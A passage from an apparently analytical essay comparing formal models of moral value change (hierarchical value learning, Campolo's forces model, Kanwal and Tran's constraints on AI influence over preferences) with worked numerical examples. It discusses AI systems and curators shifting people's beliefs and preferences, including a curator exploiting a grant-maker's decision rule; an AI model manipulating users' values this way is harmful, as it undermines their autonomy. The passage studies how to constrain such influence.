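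The inference is *hierarchical*, meaning that the child draws conclusions about individuals and the community at the same time. Suppose each adult values one relative as much as either two strangers or ten. In a family-centred community 80 per cent of adults hold the higher value, and in an impartial community 20 per cent do. The child at first thinks it is equally likely to be in either community. It then sees a woman save her brother and let five strangers drown. An adult who holds the higher value would do this nine times in ten, and one who holds the lower value would do it once in ten.

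| Claim | Child's credence before | Child's credence after |
|---|---|---|
| This woman values a relative at ten strangers | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The community is family-centred | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| The next adult the child meets values a relative at ten strangers | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The child has observed one choice and learned something about people it has never seen. This is how the model explains why children can form broad moral expectations from a few observations.

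A child can learn what other people value without coming to value it, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two *meta-values* that govern how the child sets its own weights. The child tries to bring its weights closer to those of the people it cares about, and to make its principles consistent with its own attachments. A man who gives little weight to foreigners and then comes to love his foreign daughter-in-law can deal with the inconsistency by treating her as an exception or by giving all foreigners more weight. If enough people do the latter, a community's values can change a lot within a few generations.

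This is the only model here that distinguishes evidence about values from the process of acquiring them. In it, a curator can shape the child's values by choosing which adults the child watches or whom it becomes attached to. A child who saw only a selection of adults could correct for this by conditionalising on how they were selected, provided the modeller includes the selection process in the probabilities. This correction doesn't apply to attachments, because they are not evidence. The model also cannot represent an argument that shows the child a consequence it hadn't noticed.

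### Reasoning as one force among several

In April 2026, Campolo described a model that includes reasoning alongside habit and emotion. The agent begins as what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a *wanton*, meaning that it acts on its desires without any view about which of them should move it. Each reflex, habit or emotion is a force, represented by a list of numbers for how strongly it pushes towards each available action. The agent adds up the lists and takes the action with the highest total. Reasoning can change only one of the forces, the agent's sense of what is worth doing.

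The grant-maker's forces after her hour in the headset might look like this:

| Force | Human grant | Animal grant | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Aversion from the headset | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| What seems worth doing | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **0** |

A funder chooses an animal grant, although a human grant seems more worth doing to her. No single utility function describes her well, so the model treats her as a collection of causes that may conflict.

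Campolo argues that such an agent can stop being a wanton and come to favour some of its own forces over others. It learns to reason because reasoning helps with many tasks, from finding food to ranking one need above another. If this skill is general enough, the agent will sooner or later apply it to itself. It then notices that different reasoning would have led it to act differently, and wonders whether its reasoning is any good. It will think it better to act on reliable ways of working out what is worth doing than on unreliable ones, and it will see habits and emotions that don't help with this as much like unreliable reasoning. Campolo also assumes the earlier claim that such agents come to agree about suffering and wellbeing.

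The model defines the forces and their sum precisely, but Campolo says it doesn't yet formalise the reasoning, and uses the steps of the argument to derive properties that a formal version should have. It would have to capture how the agent learns to reason because doing so is useful, how that skill carries over to new and abstract subjects, and how the results affect what seems worth doing. One suggestion is to define reasoning as whatever is useful in many different contexts and try to prove the other properties. Even then, someone would have to check that a given AI system meets the theorem's conditions, which Campolo expects to be very hard.

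The addition rule also cannot represent a reason to ignore one of the forces. Suppose the grant-maker learns that the headset gave a false picture of crates, and concludes that her aversion is no guide to anything. In a sum, this conclusion can only count as a force against the aversion. For the human grant to come out ahead, the conclusion must raise it by more than 1, as if she had found a new reason to help people. To represent her conclusion correctly, the model would need to let reasoning change the size of the other forces.

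*Free agents*, a post that Campolo published in December 2023, gives reasoning more structure. It represents the world as a map of states, each with a number for how desirable the agent finds it. The agent can move around the map and perform mental actions, such as loading information into a workspace, comparing it with a memory or changing it. A sequence of these mental actions can end with the agent revising the numbers, so its reasoning can change its values. A commenter proposed that the agent should keep many world models and many ways of assigning value, each with a probability, and reason about all of them in a roughly Bayesian way. The commenter also noted that assigning values to states but not to acts takes a position in ethics, because it assumes that only outcomes matter.

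### Separating beliefs from preferences

Kanwal and Tran, whose limits on influence would have interrupted Daniel's jazz lessons, take the work on Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes further. They divide the person's cognitive state into beliefs b and preferences θ. The preferences come in layers, which run from immediate wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. They also divide what the AI system does into its actions a and an interaction structure m, which covers how it presents information and frames options. Designers and institutions control m, so the division helps to show whether an influence came from the algorithm or from the people who built the screen around it. With x for the state of the world, each step follows

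(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m).

This deals with the ambiguity about Bob. Good evidence about his doctor should reverse the videos' effect if they changed b but not his deeper preferences, θ, but it may not if they changed θ.

Kanwal and Tran propose three constraints besides the limits on influence and the requirement that people approve of the outcome at the end. The system must not leave a person's layers of preference in lasting conflict, as when someone takes on so much work to support a family that the family suffers. It must not increase the factual errors that shape the person's preferences. And when it is unsure what the person wants, it should protect their ability to choose later.

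The constraint on errors is a useful addition because it can exclude misleading selections of true material. A film cut from forty clips contains no falsehood, but it violates the constraint if viewers ignore the selection and form less accurate beliefs. Carlsmith's novel, which turns altruists into egoists, is harder to exclude because it introduces no factual error and the new egoists approve of it. The constraint on inner conflict may even favour the novel, since a contented egoist is less conflicted than an altruist who feels guilty about taking holidays. Only the limit on the size and speed of the change would exclude it.

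Kanwal and Tran leave as open research questions how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction or the distance between two sets of preferences, how much of each to allow, and what to compare the person with. Until these questions are answered, the framework can't be used to determine whether a particular system breaks the rules.

### How the models compare

In the table below, "yes" means that a model has a definite part for the requirement. "Room" means that a modeller could fit the requirement into a more general part, such as θ, but would have to work out how it behaves. "No" means that the model would have to change. The scores are judgements, and a defender of any of the models could dispute one or two.

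| Requirement | Dynamic Reward MDPs | Reward learning | Reason-based preferences | Hierarchical learning | Forces | Kanwal and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values separate from beliefs | Room | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selection of observations | Room | Room | No | Room | No | Room |
| Steps of reasoning | Room | No | No | No | Room | Room |
| Attention | Room | No | Yes | No | Room | Room |
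| Experience beyond propositions | Room | Room | Room | Room | Yes | Room |
| Judging one's own reasoning | No | No | No | No | In words only | Room |
| Others' power over inputs | Yes | Room | No | No | No | Yes |
| Standard for a change | Room | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

A flexible model of moral reasoning can still be far from successful. A variable that can hold any cognitive state is compatible with anything a person might do, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how it changes.

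No model in the table has a specific component for the selection of observations or the steps of reasoning, and only Campolo's describes how an agent might judge its own reasoning. Other theories cover the first two. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion represents selection exactly for an agent with a fixed utility function. A logical inductor represents steps of reasoning, but it assigns only credences and has no values.

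### Whether one model could meet every requirement

It isn't hard to combine all the parts in a small enough problem. Let p be the grant-maker's credence that pigs dread pain, w the weight she gives to the suffering of an animal that dreads pain, and a a multiplier for attention, normally 1. She values the animal grant at 2 × p × w × a and the human grant at 1. A curator tries one method after another, moving on when one fails.

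| What happens | p | w | a | Value of animal grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| She sees five clips and knows that they came from forty | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| She hears the comparison between a pig and a dog | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| She spends an hour in the headset | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.14 |
| She wakes up the next morning | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

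She corrects for the selection, so the film has no effect. From the argument, she learns that her own views have a consequence she hadn't noticed. The headset session holds her attention for the rest of the day and leaves her with a small aversion. She gives the money to animals if she decides that evening, but to people if she distrusts her judgement after vivid experiences and has a rule of sleeping on such decisions. A curator who knows about her rule could bring the deadline forward, or offer another session that adds a further 0.05 to w and makes the two grants equal.

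This works because every list in it is short. She knows how many clips there were, and the curator has one argument. If she had to consider every rule a speaker might use to choose what to say, and the claims had endless consequences, Demski's impossibility argument about honest speakers would apply. A model of a real person has to use limited versions of both requirements, but this loses little because real people don't consider every possible rule either.

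The model must also limit how far an agent can judge her own reasoning. The headset might raise her trust in vivid experiences too, and she would then drop her rule about sleeping on decisions just when she needed it. We could give her a second rule about when to change the first, but the headset could affect that rule too. At some level, the model has to hold a rule fixed or let it change for reasons she doesn't assess.

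The hardest things to combine in a formal model are an accurate description of people and a strict standard for changing their values. If attention and aversion can alter w, anyone who controls the grant-maker's experiences can alter the values she should expect to end up with. She can do the same herself by choosing the order of her years at the sanctuary and the hospital. Her moral development is therefore riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, as is that of anyone whose values depend partly on the order of their experiences. A standard that permits only uninfluenceable learning would rule out nearly all moral education.

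The standard has to permit some of these influences and forbid others, and the criteria of legitimacy, such as who steers the change, are meant to distinguish them. We could add these criteria to the model by recording what caused each change in w and whether the grant-maker could have stopped it. Her record would separately list 0.10 from an argument she was free to reject and 0.05 from an aversion she couldn't help. Whether she should subtract the 0.05 before she decides depends on whether the aversion reflected something true about crates, and on a subjectivist view there may be no answer to that until she has decided how to reflect.
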